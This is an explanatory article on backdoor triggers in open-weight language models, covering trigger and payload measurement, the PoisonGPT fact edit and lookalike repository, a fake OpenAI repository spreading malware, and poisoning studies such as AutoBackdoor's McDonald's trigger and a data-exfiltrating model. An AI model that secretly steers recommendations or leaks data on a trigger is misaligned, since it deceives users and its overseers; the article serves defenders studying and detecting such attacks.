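# Backdoor triggers in downloaded AI models: how a hidden phrase can steer recommendations, and what testing can reveal

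## What a backdoor trigger in a model is

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone has deliberately built in and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition. For example, a company might use an AI assistant to compare suppliers. Over hundreds of requests, the assistant weighs price, delivery time and reliability, and its recommendations look fair. Then an employee writes a request that happens to contain the words "end-of-quarter restock", and the assistant recommends supplier A, with sensible-sounding reasons. When the next request omits those words, the comparison is fair again. Nobody in the office has reason to suspect the phrase, which is normal in a purchasing request, and anyone who tried the assistant without it saw nothing wrong.

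The phrase here is the trigger, the input feature that switches the backdoor on. The recommendation of supplier A is the payload, meaning what the model does once triggered. A trigger need not be a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists rare tokens, combinations of two or three ordinary terms, dates, languages, organisations, text returned by a web page or tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of conversation. Whoever builds the backdoor wants the payload to appear reliably after the trigger, normal behaviour everywhere else, and few accidental activations. These aims conflict to some degree. An everyday phrase attracts less notice than a nonsense string, but more people will type it by chance.

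### What a download contains

A language model consists of weights and code that uses them to produce output. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the weights as large tables of numbers that form the core of the model. Training sets those numbers, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them. A person who opens a checkpoint sees only numbers and won't find a written rule such as "after this phrase, recommend A", even if the model behaves that way.

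Few users train a model from scratch. Most start with a released model, called the base model, and often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can then publish the result as a complete set of weights or as an adapter, a small file of additional weights that works only with the base model. The course page *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommends adapters as the default for beginners because they are small and keep the change separate from the base weights. A merged model combines the two in one file, which is convenient but mixes the change into the base weights. A quantized copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision to use less memory. Quantization changes numbers throughout the file, so a difference between a copy and the original is weak evidence of tampering.

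Modified copies make up a large share of model downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Their data includes image models as well as text models. In the year to August 2025, three groups that mostly repackage other developers' models accounted for over 22% of downloads. In their sample of the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. The number of modified copies has kept growing. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, has 151,448 derivatives, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones added a day through the first seven months of 2026.

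A copy can also be several steps removed from its source. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 language model over five generations. IBM's release had eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies, and two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an uploader can name the base model in the page's metadata, and the site then labels the copy as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized version. The entry is the uploader's own account of where the weights came from, and someone who has secretly altered a model can fill it in too.

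Most derivatives exist because people want a smaller or more specialised model, and being a derivative is not a sign of tampering. But at least one party besides the original developer had the chance to change the weights. Matsuoka's possible culprits include the fine-tuner, the adapter author, the quantizer, a compromised distribution service, and insiders at the original developer, who have the broadest access.

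### Measuring what a phrase does

The natural test is to send the same request twice, with and without the suspected phrase, and to compare how often the model recommends A. For a phrase t:

shift(t) = P(recommends A | request with t) − P(recommends A | same request without t)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a tester writes 50 purchasing requests that each offer the assistant three suppliers. Without the phrase, the assistant recommends supplier A in 15 of them, or 30%. When the tester adds the phrase to each request and changes nothing else, the assistant recommends A in 45 of 50, or 90%. The shift is 90 − 30 = 60 percentage points. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the phrase clearly matters here, but the test could easily miss a true shift of 10 points.

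Backdoor researchers more often report the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. In the example, that is 90%. Measuring the trigger's effect on recommendations also requires subtracting the rate without the trigger, because the model would have recommended supplier A in about 15 of those 50 requests anyway.

The attack success rate alone overstates a backdoor's effect on recommendations, because it includes those the model would have made anyway. This is hardly a problem with a model that classifies road signs. A clean one almost never mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, so the success rate nearly equals the shift the backdoor causes.

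The success rate also depends on how many times the tester inserts the trigger and how long the text is. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, point out that one insertion may do nothing in a long text, while many insertions in a short one may push the rate to 100%. They instead counted how many insertions it took to change the model's answer. For one set of triggers, the average was 2.40 in Amazon reviews and 1.88 in tweets.

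False activation is when the payload appears without the trigger. When the payload is a recommendation for brand A, this is hard to see in any single answer, because A is sometimes the right choice. The tester can detect it only as a raised rate of recommending A on requests without the phrase. To tell whether the rate is raised, the tester needs to compare it with another, ideally that of a reference model, which is a trusted copy of the same or a closely related model. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, which is another problem for the builder.

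A large shift alone does not prove a backdoor. "End-of-quarter restock" suggests urgency, and if supplier A delivers fastest, a model without a backdoor should recommend it more often when the prompt contains that phrase. The reference model also helps here, since it should show roughly the same legitimate shift.

### Four problems that look alike

An assistant that keeps recommending supplier A may have a backdoor in its weights, but three other causes can produce the same answers, and they require different remedies.

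An attacker can hide conventional malware in a model file or its metadata, and it runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft recommends ordinary security practice and malware scanning as the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights is a conditional rule that the model has learned. The rule takes effect through the same arithmetic that produces every other answer, so a scanner that looks for executable code cannot detect it.

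Prompt injection puts the attacker's instructions into the input each time. A supplier's web page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to rank that supplier first, and an unaltered model may follow it. A trigger phrase, by contrast, need not contain any instruction, and it has no effect on a clean model beyond its ordinary meaning. Matsuoka also describes cases in between, where an attacker plants a dormant instruction in an assistant's long-term memory, its document store or one of its plugins. From the outside, this can look just like a backdoor in the weights, although the weights are clean.

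A model may recommend supplier A too often because its training text mentions A often and favourably, without anyone having planned it. This ordinary bias usually raises the rate of recommending A both with and without the phrase, so it largely cancels out in the shift. But a model can also accidentally learn to associate A with one particular product or phrase, which does produce a shift, so the formula can't establish whether anyone intended the effect.

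A useful check is to replace the downloaded weights with the original developer's and change nothing else. If a downstream party planted a backdoor, its effect goes away. A prompt injection may well still work because the hostile text is still in the input, and any bias from the base model also remains. Removing an infected file removes the code inside it but doesn't undo what that code has already done to the computer. The check fails if the original developer planted the backdoor, because the replacement weights also contain it.

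### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Attackers usually create a backdoor by training the model on a mix of normal examples and poisoned ones, which are written to teach it the link between trigger and payload. Training adjusts the weights to fit both. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) compares the result to two networks side by side, one that does the job and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user would notice the different design, so training has to fit both functions into the same set of weights. In their road-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons, the network's small computing units, that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

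The other route is to edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues amplified the signals going into the backdoor's neurons to strengthen a backdoor that training had already created. Accuracy on triggered images fell further, and accuracy on clean images also fell, though more slowly. A large edit can therefore show up in routine accuracy tests.

The history of the subject also begins with their road-sign experiment. The attackers' model classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs as speed limits when a small sticker-like image was on the sign, while its average accuracy on clean signs stayed within about three percentage points of that of a model without the backdoor. They then retrained it on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and the backdoor partly survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. However, they retrained only the last layers of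 the network, whereas people who adapt text models usually retrain all of the weights. Two results from 2021 dealt with this harder case. In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor into BERT, Google's widely used text model, without knowing how later users would use it, and then adapted the model to ten tasks. On clean inputs most scores fell by less than 1%, though one fell by 7.7%. On triggered inputs the scores fell by roughly 20% to 100%. Shen and colleagues tied each trigger to a fixed internal representation instead of a particular answer, so that any classifier built on the model would receive the same signal whenever the trigger appeared. They could not know beforehand which answer a trigger would produce, but with eight triggers they could reach 90% to 95% of the possible answers in tasks with four categories. They uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face and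 reported it, and the company confirmed the threat.

Nearly all of this early work concerned classifiers and similar models, which choose a label or mark a passage in a text, so a tester can compare their output with the correct one. Researchers have since turned to models that write, where there may be no single correct answer and a biased recommendation can read as well as an honest one. Microsoft cites an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which a model behaved normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and several kinds of later safety training failed to remove the backdoor.

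A backdoor can do more damage in a model that can act. If an assistant only drafts a comparison, a person still decides what to buy, but an assistant with access to the ordering system can buy from supplier A before anyone reads its reasons. Matsuoka therefore argues that the damage depends as much on a model's permissions as on its weights. His worst case is a dormant backdoor that sets off destructive actions across many agents at once. Researchers have demonstrated each part separately, but he found no publicly documented case of the whole sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

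## How altered models reach users: PoisonGPT and a fake OpenAI repository

An attacker who has altered a model still has to get someone to use it, and the simplest way is to publish it under a name people trust. Huynh and Hardouin did this on Hugging Face in *PoisonGPT* (2023), with a model they had edited to give one false answer. In 2026 unknown attackers did something similar on the same site, using a fake OpenAI repository to spread malware.

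### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin wrote for Mithril Security, a company that was about to launch a tool for certifying where models come from. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Gagarin was the first human in space but never went to the moon. Their article shows the edited model answering another question correctly.

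They did this with a published method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact in a trained model without using poisoned examples. ROME treats part of the network as a store of associations, where the internal representation of a subject retrieves facts about it. It adjusts the weights there so that the chosen subject retrieves a different fact, and is designed to disturb other associations as little as possible. In a well-known demonstration, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

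PoisonGPT is a borderline case of a backdoor because its trigger is a topic rather than a secret phrase. Anyone who asks about the moon landing gets the false answer, so a tester could find it by chance. But the model can be asked about far more facts than any tester checks.

To distribute the model, Huynh and Hardouin opened a Hugging Face account called "EleuterAI", leaving out the h in EleutherAI. They needed a lookalike because only EleutherAI's own administrators can upload to its account, so the trick depended on users mistyping or misreading the name. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two publicly called the model malicious. Huynh and Hardouin do not report in their article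 how many people were fooled, so the experiment shows that such an upload was possible but not how well it would work on real users.

### Why a benchmark score looked the same

Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that measures whether a model recognises hateful statements about groups of people. The models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. They don't report either model's score or results from any other benchmark. They concluded that if the original model had passed a safety threshold, the edited one would have passed too.

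ToxiGen does not test historical facts, so it was never likely to pick up this edit. A history benchmark would have done little better, though, because a benchmark score is an average:

score = correct answers ÷ number of questions

If a test has 1,000 questions and the edit turns one right answer into a wrong one, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points. A drop that small wouldn't prompt anyone to investigate, because a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score.

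An average also hides changes that cancel out. If an edit corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 19 right ones, the score rises by only 0.1 points, although 39 answers have changed. A tester who has both models can find all 39 by comparing their answers to each question, but this works only for questions in the benchmark.

A trigger phrase makes a backdoor even harder to detect with benchmarks. If no test question contains the phrase, the backdoor never switches on, however many questions there are. Most benchmarks also mark answers as right or wrong, so if three suppliers are all defensible choices, the score won't reveal that the model has started recommending one of them more often.

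Other altered models have scored differently from clean ones on some benchmarks. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a model fine-tuned on clean data with models given backdoors that stop them refusing requests or change the sentiment they express. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same on three benchmarks of common sense and school science (Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the change ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. Simple fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour well beyond their response to the trigger.

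A buyer could conclude little from such a score alone. Some of the backdoored models scored higher than the clean one, and legitimate fine-tuning can also change scores. The experimenters could attribute the differences to the poisoned data because they had trained a clean version for comparison, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found an impostor on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes the model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's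 PDF. They changed the installation instructions to tell users to run a script from the repository.

The script first ran decoy code with made-up training output to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, several more steps led to a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a visible error.

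The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns, either a first name, a last name and digits (504 accounts) or an adjective, a noun and digits (153 accounts). This is strong evidence that the likes were fake. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads. Downloading the repository did not infect a computer unless the user also ran the script, and the number of victims is unknown.

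HiddenLayer also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical script that contacted the same address. One was called "DeepSeek-V4-Pro", and the names of the other five suggested compressed, merged or otherwise modified versions of Qwen and other models. These names were a good disguise because users are accustomed to downloading modified versions from unfamiliar accounts. One of the servers had links to an earlier campaign that spread malware through npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages, and HiddenLayer thinks the two campaigns may be connected.

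The episode shows that an impostor can reach the top of Hugging Face within a day, and that neither a convincing model card nor a high download count establishes who is behind a model. It does not show that models with behavioural backdoors are circulating, because the script caused the harm and HiddenLayer reports no tampering with any model's weights. The attackers had little reason to alter the weights, since they could use stolen passwords immediately, whereas a biased recommendation would help them only if the victim later used the model for a relevant decision.

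### An hour's work for under $100

Altering a model's behaviour has nevertheless become cheap. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, described on social media how she had poisoned an open-weight model. The French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes her post. She started with a harmless change, fine-tuning a model to write JavaScript names in one style even when the user explicitly asked for another. Once that worked, she trained it to write code with a security hole that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. Ten poisoned examples were enough, and the work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Digital Trends gives the same figures. Paxton-Fear also found that larger models were easier to poison.

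The published evidence behind these numbers is thin. Neither account names the model, gives a success rate or describes a trigger phrase. If the model wrote unsafe code on every request, it was poisoned but had no backdoor in the strict sense, and an ordinary security review of its code could have found the problem. It is unclear how many clean examples she mixed with the ten poisoned ones. The ten examples for insecure code therefore don't establish how many are needed to steer a recommendation, which the AutoBackdoor experiments test directly.

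Other people have reported needing similarly few resources. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a coding model that behaves like its base model except that it adds a malicious script to web pages it writes. Another example is an email filter that classifies any message from the author's own web domain as safe, however suspicious its content. The domain name is the trigger, and the person who benefits can supply it by sending an email. Fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics card were enough to produce a reliable backdoor.

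David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, built a model that, according to the French article, is designed to send data out through an email tool when someone uses it for drug discovery, without the user noticing. Kaplan uses it to criticise a popular rule of thumb that an AI agent becomes dangerous when it combines private data, untrusted input and a way to send information out. Limiting an assistant to internal documents might make a company that follows this rule feel safe, but it would not remove the hostile behaviour in Kaplan's model, which was in the weights from the start.

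### What a scan of the repository can find

Repository scanners look mainly for unsafe code. Developers have long stored weights in Python's pickle format, which can carry commands that run when someone opens the file, so scanners check these files for suspicious commands and known malware. The newer safetensors format stores the weights and some descriptive data but no executable code, which largely removes this risk from the weights file.

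Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the software company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. The count covers only code, so it does not measure how many models have altered behaviour.

Even malicious code can be hard to detect. The fake Privacy Filter's script fetched its instructions from another site, so the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository. A scanner could still have flagged the script, which switched off a security check and then ran whatever command it received. The repository reached the top of the trending list despite whatever checks were in place.

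PoisonGPT needed no suspicious code. ROME changes some of the model's weights and leaves its design as it was. A scanner can recognise a known virus by its bytes, but there is no comparable list of bad weights, and legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, which an analyst can take apart and understand without the source code. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, even with access to all its weights.

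### Exact versions, hashes and signatures

Even if a scan can't show whether a model's weights are safe, a user can make sure that the weights they install are the ones they tested. A repository's owner can replace its files at any time, and a download by name normally fetches the latest version, so the model a company tested in March may not be the one it installs in May. The company can prevent this by specifying an exact version, using the identifier that the site gives to every change. It will then get the same files each time, including any backdoor that was there in March. Fixing the version doesn't control what the files download when they run, so a user who had done this with the fake Privacy Filter would still have received whatever malware the attackers were serving that day.

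A file hash is a short string that a standard formula calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and with a modern formula nobody can in practice construct another file with the same one. If EleutherAI publishes the hash of GPT-J-6B and a user's copy matches it, the user has exactly the file EleutherAI meant. The hash has to come from a trustworthy source, because any hash displayed on the fake EleuterAI page would have matched PoisonGPT.

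The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the secret key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. The user still needs to know whose key it is, because an impostor can sign files with their own key.

Applied to the cases so far, and to a backdoor planted inside the real developer, the checks would do the following:

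| Check | PoisonGPT | Fake Privacy Filter | Backdoor planted at the real developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan for unsafe code | Misses it | May flag the script | Misses it |
| Exact version, or hash from the download page | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hash or signature checked against the real developer | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |

The last column shows the important limit. If an employee trains a backdoor into a model before the company signs it, the signature is still valid. It proves who published the file and that it is unchanged, but not whether the publisher or its staff were honest.

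*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, is more optimistic. It argues that signing and control over account names solved the problem of malicious copies years ago. A hostile fine-tune has a new hash, so it doesn't affect anyone whose download is set to accept only the original release. That is correct for people who want the original, but many users want a quantized or specialised copy, and honest copies of that kind also have new hashes. A hash can show that a copy differs from the original, but not what the difference does. Comparing the weights themselves can reveal somewhat more.

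Huynh and Hardouin wanted a stronger guarantee, a cryptographic record that ties a set of weights to the data and code that produced them. Mithril Security planned to release an open-source tool to create such records. A record could have exposed PoisonGPT, because EleutherAI's training process alone would not have produced the edited weights. It would help less against poisoned training data, because it would correctly identify the dataset but someone would still have to find the ten bad examples in it.

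flyingpenguin thinks an independent party should retrain the model and compare the two versions, an idea it takes from conventional software. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, that secretly added a backdoor to whatever it compiled, including new versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code would not have revealed the backdoor. A later defence is to rebuild the compiler using a second, independent compiler and check that the results are identical. Huynh and Hardouin explain that this is hard to copy for AI because small random differences in hardware and software cause two honest training runs to produce different weights, and a second run of a large model is often too expensive anyway. An auditor who does retrain a model would have to compare the two models' behaviour instead of looking for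 identical files, again without knowing which phrase to test.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pre-trained components, but it leaves the choice of method open. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, after a postponement that The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

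### Whether anyone has found one in use

No one has publicly confirmed a deliberately planted behavioural backdoor in a widely used open model. Semgrep made the most recent explicit statement of this on 10 July 2026, referring to deliberate poisoning of any kind. It was arguing for far more auditing, so it had good reason to mention a case if it knew of one. Researchers created and disclosed the backdoored models that appeared on Hugging Face under PoisonGPT's false name and in the 2021 experiment by Shen and colleagues.

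An empty record is less reassuring if backdoors are hard to notice, and Semgrep believes there is no reliable way to detect them. flyingpenguin replies that public weights are what an auditor needs, and points to an Anthropic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. However, Anthropic had planted the backdoors in that test itself, so it could check the detector against known answers, which nobody can do for an unfamiliar download.

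Steered recommendations are also harder to notice than malware. Malware leaves traces such as strange network connections and emptied wallets, which HiddenLayer could follow from one repository to six others. A company whose assistant steers it to supplier A receives the goods it ordered, perhaps at a slightly worse price, and has nothing obvious to report. Such backdoors may well be rare, since stealing passwords is easier, but a little-known fine-tune aimed at one industry could go unexamined for a long time because the most popular models get most of the scrutiny.

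## Making a model recommend one brand: the AutoBackdoor experiments

PoisonGPT gave a wrong answer to one question. To steer recommendations, an attacker has to teach the model a tendency, because customers word their requests in many different ways and the answer has to fit each of them. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this, which is to train a model to answer as though every question on a chosen topic ended with an instruction that nobody had typed.

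### A hidden instruction tied to a topic

Yan and colleagues call the missing instruction a virtual prompt. In one experiment, the topic was Joe Biden and the virtual prompt was an instruction to use a subtly more negative tone. A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan then gets the answer the model would have given if asked for a negative analysis. The input contains only the user's question, unlike in an ordinary prompt injection.

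Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question on the topic with an answer written by following the instruction, but leaves the instruction out. The model learns from enough of these pairs to slant its answers without being instructed to. Yan and colleagues used Alpaca, an early open model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and replaced 520 of these (1%) with poisoned ones. They then asked 200 new questions on each topic and had ChatGPT classify the tone of the answers.

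| Topic | Negative answers, clean model | Negative answers, backdoored model | Shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | 6% | 72% | 66 |
| Abortion | 10% | 32% | 22 |

The clean column matters even more when the attacker wants praise. With a virtual prompt that asked for a positive tone, 97% of answers about OpenAI were positive, but the clean model was already positive in 82% of its answers. The shift was only 15 points, even though 97% is higher than the 72% in the table.

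Yan and colleagues also trained a model on extra questions about the same topics with honest answers. Its share of negative answers stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, so the slant in the poisoned answers caused the change, rather than exposure to the topic. Even 52 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden to 40%, and 26 examples raised it to 26%. Using more than 520 did not raise it further, probably because some questions ask for a plain fact or a list of achievements, where a negative answer would be out of place.

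Abortion was the hardest topic to shift and OpenAI the easiest. Yan and colleagues suspect this is because the model's original training text contained a lot about abortion and little about OpenAI, which was then a fairly new name. If they are right, an attacker would find it easier to change what a model writes about an obscure supplier than about a well-known one.

Routine quality checks would have missed this bias. GPT-4 rated the backdoored Biden model 5.0 out of 10 on general questions and the clean model 5.1. The score on questions about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3, but a tester would have to score those questions separately to see the drop. When Yan and colleagues read the answers themselves, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources.

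### Fast food and McDonald's

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a backdoor to make a model recommend one brand. They left most of the work to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps. The agent chose a trigger phrase, wrote poisoned examples around it, threw out those that read awkwardly and started the fine-tuning. With 100 poisoned examples, the process took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor and cost roughly 30 cents.

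In the main experiment, the attacker wants the model to name McDonald's whenever a question contains the words "fast food". Li and colleagues mixed 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three open models on the mixture. They then tried 50 new prompts containing the phrase and counted how many answers mentioned McDonald's.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI doesn't release the weights of these models, so they uploaded the poisoned data to its fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning creates a customised copy for one account and doesn't change the public GPT-4o. The attack would put users of a company's customised assistant at risk if someone had tampered with the company's training data.

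| Poisoned examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60.67% | 46.29% | 30.84% | 47.05% | – |
| 50 | 66.11% | 74.08% | 62.83% | – | – |
| 100 | 88.95% | 92.84% | 82.46% | 97.96% | – |
| 200 | 96.34% | 94.16% | 94.66% | 98.72% | 99.85% |

With 200 examples, every model mentioned McDonald's in at least 94% of its answers. With 50 test prompts, the margin of error around Llama's 60.67% is about 14 points, so the difference between 10 and 50 examples could be chance. Running 50 prompts once can produce only even percentages, so a figure like 66.11% must come from averaging or from a different number of prompts, and Li and colleagues don't explain which. Elsewhere in the paper they give 96.8% and 91.4% for Llama with 200 examples, under what look like the same or very similar conditions. All five models date from 2024,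 and the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones.

### How often a clean model names McDonald's

Li and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it mentioned McDonald's coherently. They searched for the name and used a GPT model to reject garbled text. This standard is generous, since an answer that lists McDonald's among five chains passes, and one that advises against McDonald's might pass too. A clean model will also meet it fairly often, because McDonald's is an obvious chain to mention when someone asks about fast food.

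The paper does contain the clean rate, but only in an appendix and only for Llama. Without any poisoning, Llama mentioned McDonald's in 33.44% of its answers. The same appendix covers four other pairs of phrase and brand, each with 200 poisoned examples:

| Trigger phrase | Brand | Clean Llama | Backdoored Llama | Shift (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fast food | McDonald's | 33.44% | 96.8% | 63 |
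| AI company | Apple | 28.61% | 94.7% | 66 |
| electric car | Tesla | 35.91% | 93.2% | 57 |
| sportswear | Nike | 28.53% | 91.6% | 63 |
| coffee shop | Starbucks | 26.15% | 95.4% | 69 |

The clean rates reflect how famous these brands are. Li and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing, which is misleading because a model that picked fast-food chains at random would seldom choose McDonald's.

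For Llama, the rates of 60.67%, 66.11%, 88.95% and 96.34% are about 27, 33, 56 and 63 points above the clean rate. The backdoor is still strong at 200 examples, but at ten it is much weaker than 60.67% suggests. If the clean rate also comes from 50 prompts, the 27-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

Mistral, Qwen and the GPT models have no published clean rate, so their shifts are unknown. This hardly matters at 200 examples, because no plausible clean rate is close to 94%, but it matters a great deal at ten. If a clean Qwen mentions McDonald's about as often as a clean Llama does, Qwen's 30.84% means that ten examples had no effect. Two cruder attacks on Qwen in the same test both scored 30.09% with ten examples, another sign that 30% may be its normal rate.

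A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the models to claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company, which a clean model would hardly ever say, so the success rate should nearly equal the shift. On Llama, the success rate was 25.49% with ten poisoned examples, close to the 27-point shift in the fast-food test, and 90.20% with 50. On Qwen, it was 13.11% with ten and only 63.14% with 200. Ten examples can therefore have some effect, but a reliable backdoor took at least 50, and 200 were not enough on Qwen.

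Li and colleagues don't report how often the backdoored models mention McDonald's when the phrase is absent. They scored the quality of general answers, which stayed at about 7 out of 10, but a model could score that well and still name McDonald's in reply to any question about lunch. It is unclear, then, whether the models learned to react to the words "fast food" or to the whole subject of eating out. Yan and colleagues did check this in their experiments, and found that steering a model on one topic had little effect on comparable topics. A backdoor designed to add a line of code to Python programs added it to 39.6% of Python answers but only 3.0% of Java answers.

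The clean rate also depends on what else the prompt contains. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three commercial models and found that they recommended only well-known brands when the products looked identical, but no longer recommended only those brands when there was any sign of a difference in quality. A general question about fast food gives the model little basis for choosing except fame, whereas a purchasing request includes prices and delivery times. The McDonald's results are therefore weak evidence about whether 200 examples could make an assistant choose supplier A over a visibly cheaper rival.

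### Rare strings and ordinary phrases

Li and colleagues compared "fast food" with older kinds of trigger, including a made-up word inserted into the question. With 200 poisoned examples, "fast food" had a success rate of 96.34% on Llama, similar to the made-up word's 94.74% or 98.72%, depending on the word's position. These test questions also seem to have been about fast food, so the clean rate inflates the results for both triggers.

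The triggers differed far more in how easy they were to spot. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 read the prompts and flag suspicious ones, it caught the made-up word nearly every time, two less conspicuous types of trigger in 40% to 70% of cases, and "fast food" in only 5% to 8%. Questions about fast food are normal, so a detector that flagged them would also flag every honest customer who asked one. Li and colleagues call this a blind spot in the detector, but no inspection of the prompts could find this backdoor, because only the answers are abnormal.

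Ordinary users will never type a made-up word, so an attacker who chooses one as the trigger must either send the request personally or get the word into something the model reads, such as a product title. An ordinary phrase requires no further work from the attacker, because every customer who asks about fast food sets off the backdoor without knowing it. Yan and colleagues considered this the main danger of their own method, since it affects well-meaning users, who far outnumber attackers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, likewise expect that someone spreading propaganda might choose the name of a celebrity or brand as the trigger.

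A tester has almost no chance of finding the made-up word by accident, but if it changes a recommendation, that is strong evidence of a backdoor, because a meaningless string has no legitimate reason to do so. "Fast food" comes up immediately in ordinary testing, but each answer looks reasonable, so a tester can detect the backdoor only by noticing that the model recommends the brand unusually often. The chance of coming across "end-of-quarter restock" is somewhere in between, because the phrase is common in purchasing requests but rare elsewhere.

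A developer who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before training. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate how well each answer fitted its question, then removed the examples with low scores. This reduced negative steering on Biden and OpenAI to about the level of a clean model, but it worked less well against positive steering on Biden and steering in either direction on abortion. It might also miss the fast-food examples, because McDonald's is a fitting answer to a question about fast food.

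Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have the training data to filter. They could add an instruction to each request telling the model to avoid bias, but this had almost no effect on Alpaca's steered opinions. On a backdoored GPT-3.5, the instruction cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

### Whether more clean data dilutes the poison

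Li and colleagues describe their 10 to 200 poisoned examples as 1% to 20%, relative to the 1,000 clean ones. Although 200 examples among 100,000 would be only 0.2%, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger dataset offers much less protection than one might expect from the lower percentage.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger string. To test for this, the researchers measured how unpredictable the output was with and without the trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the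 smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

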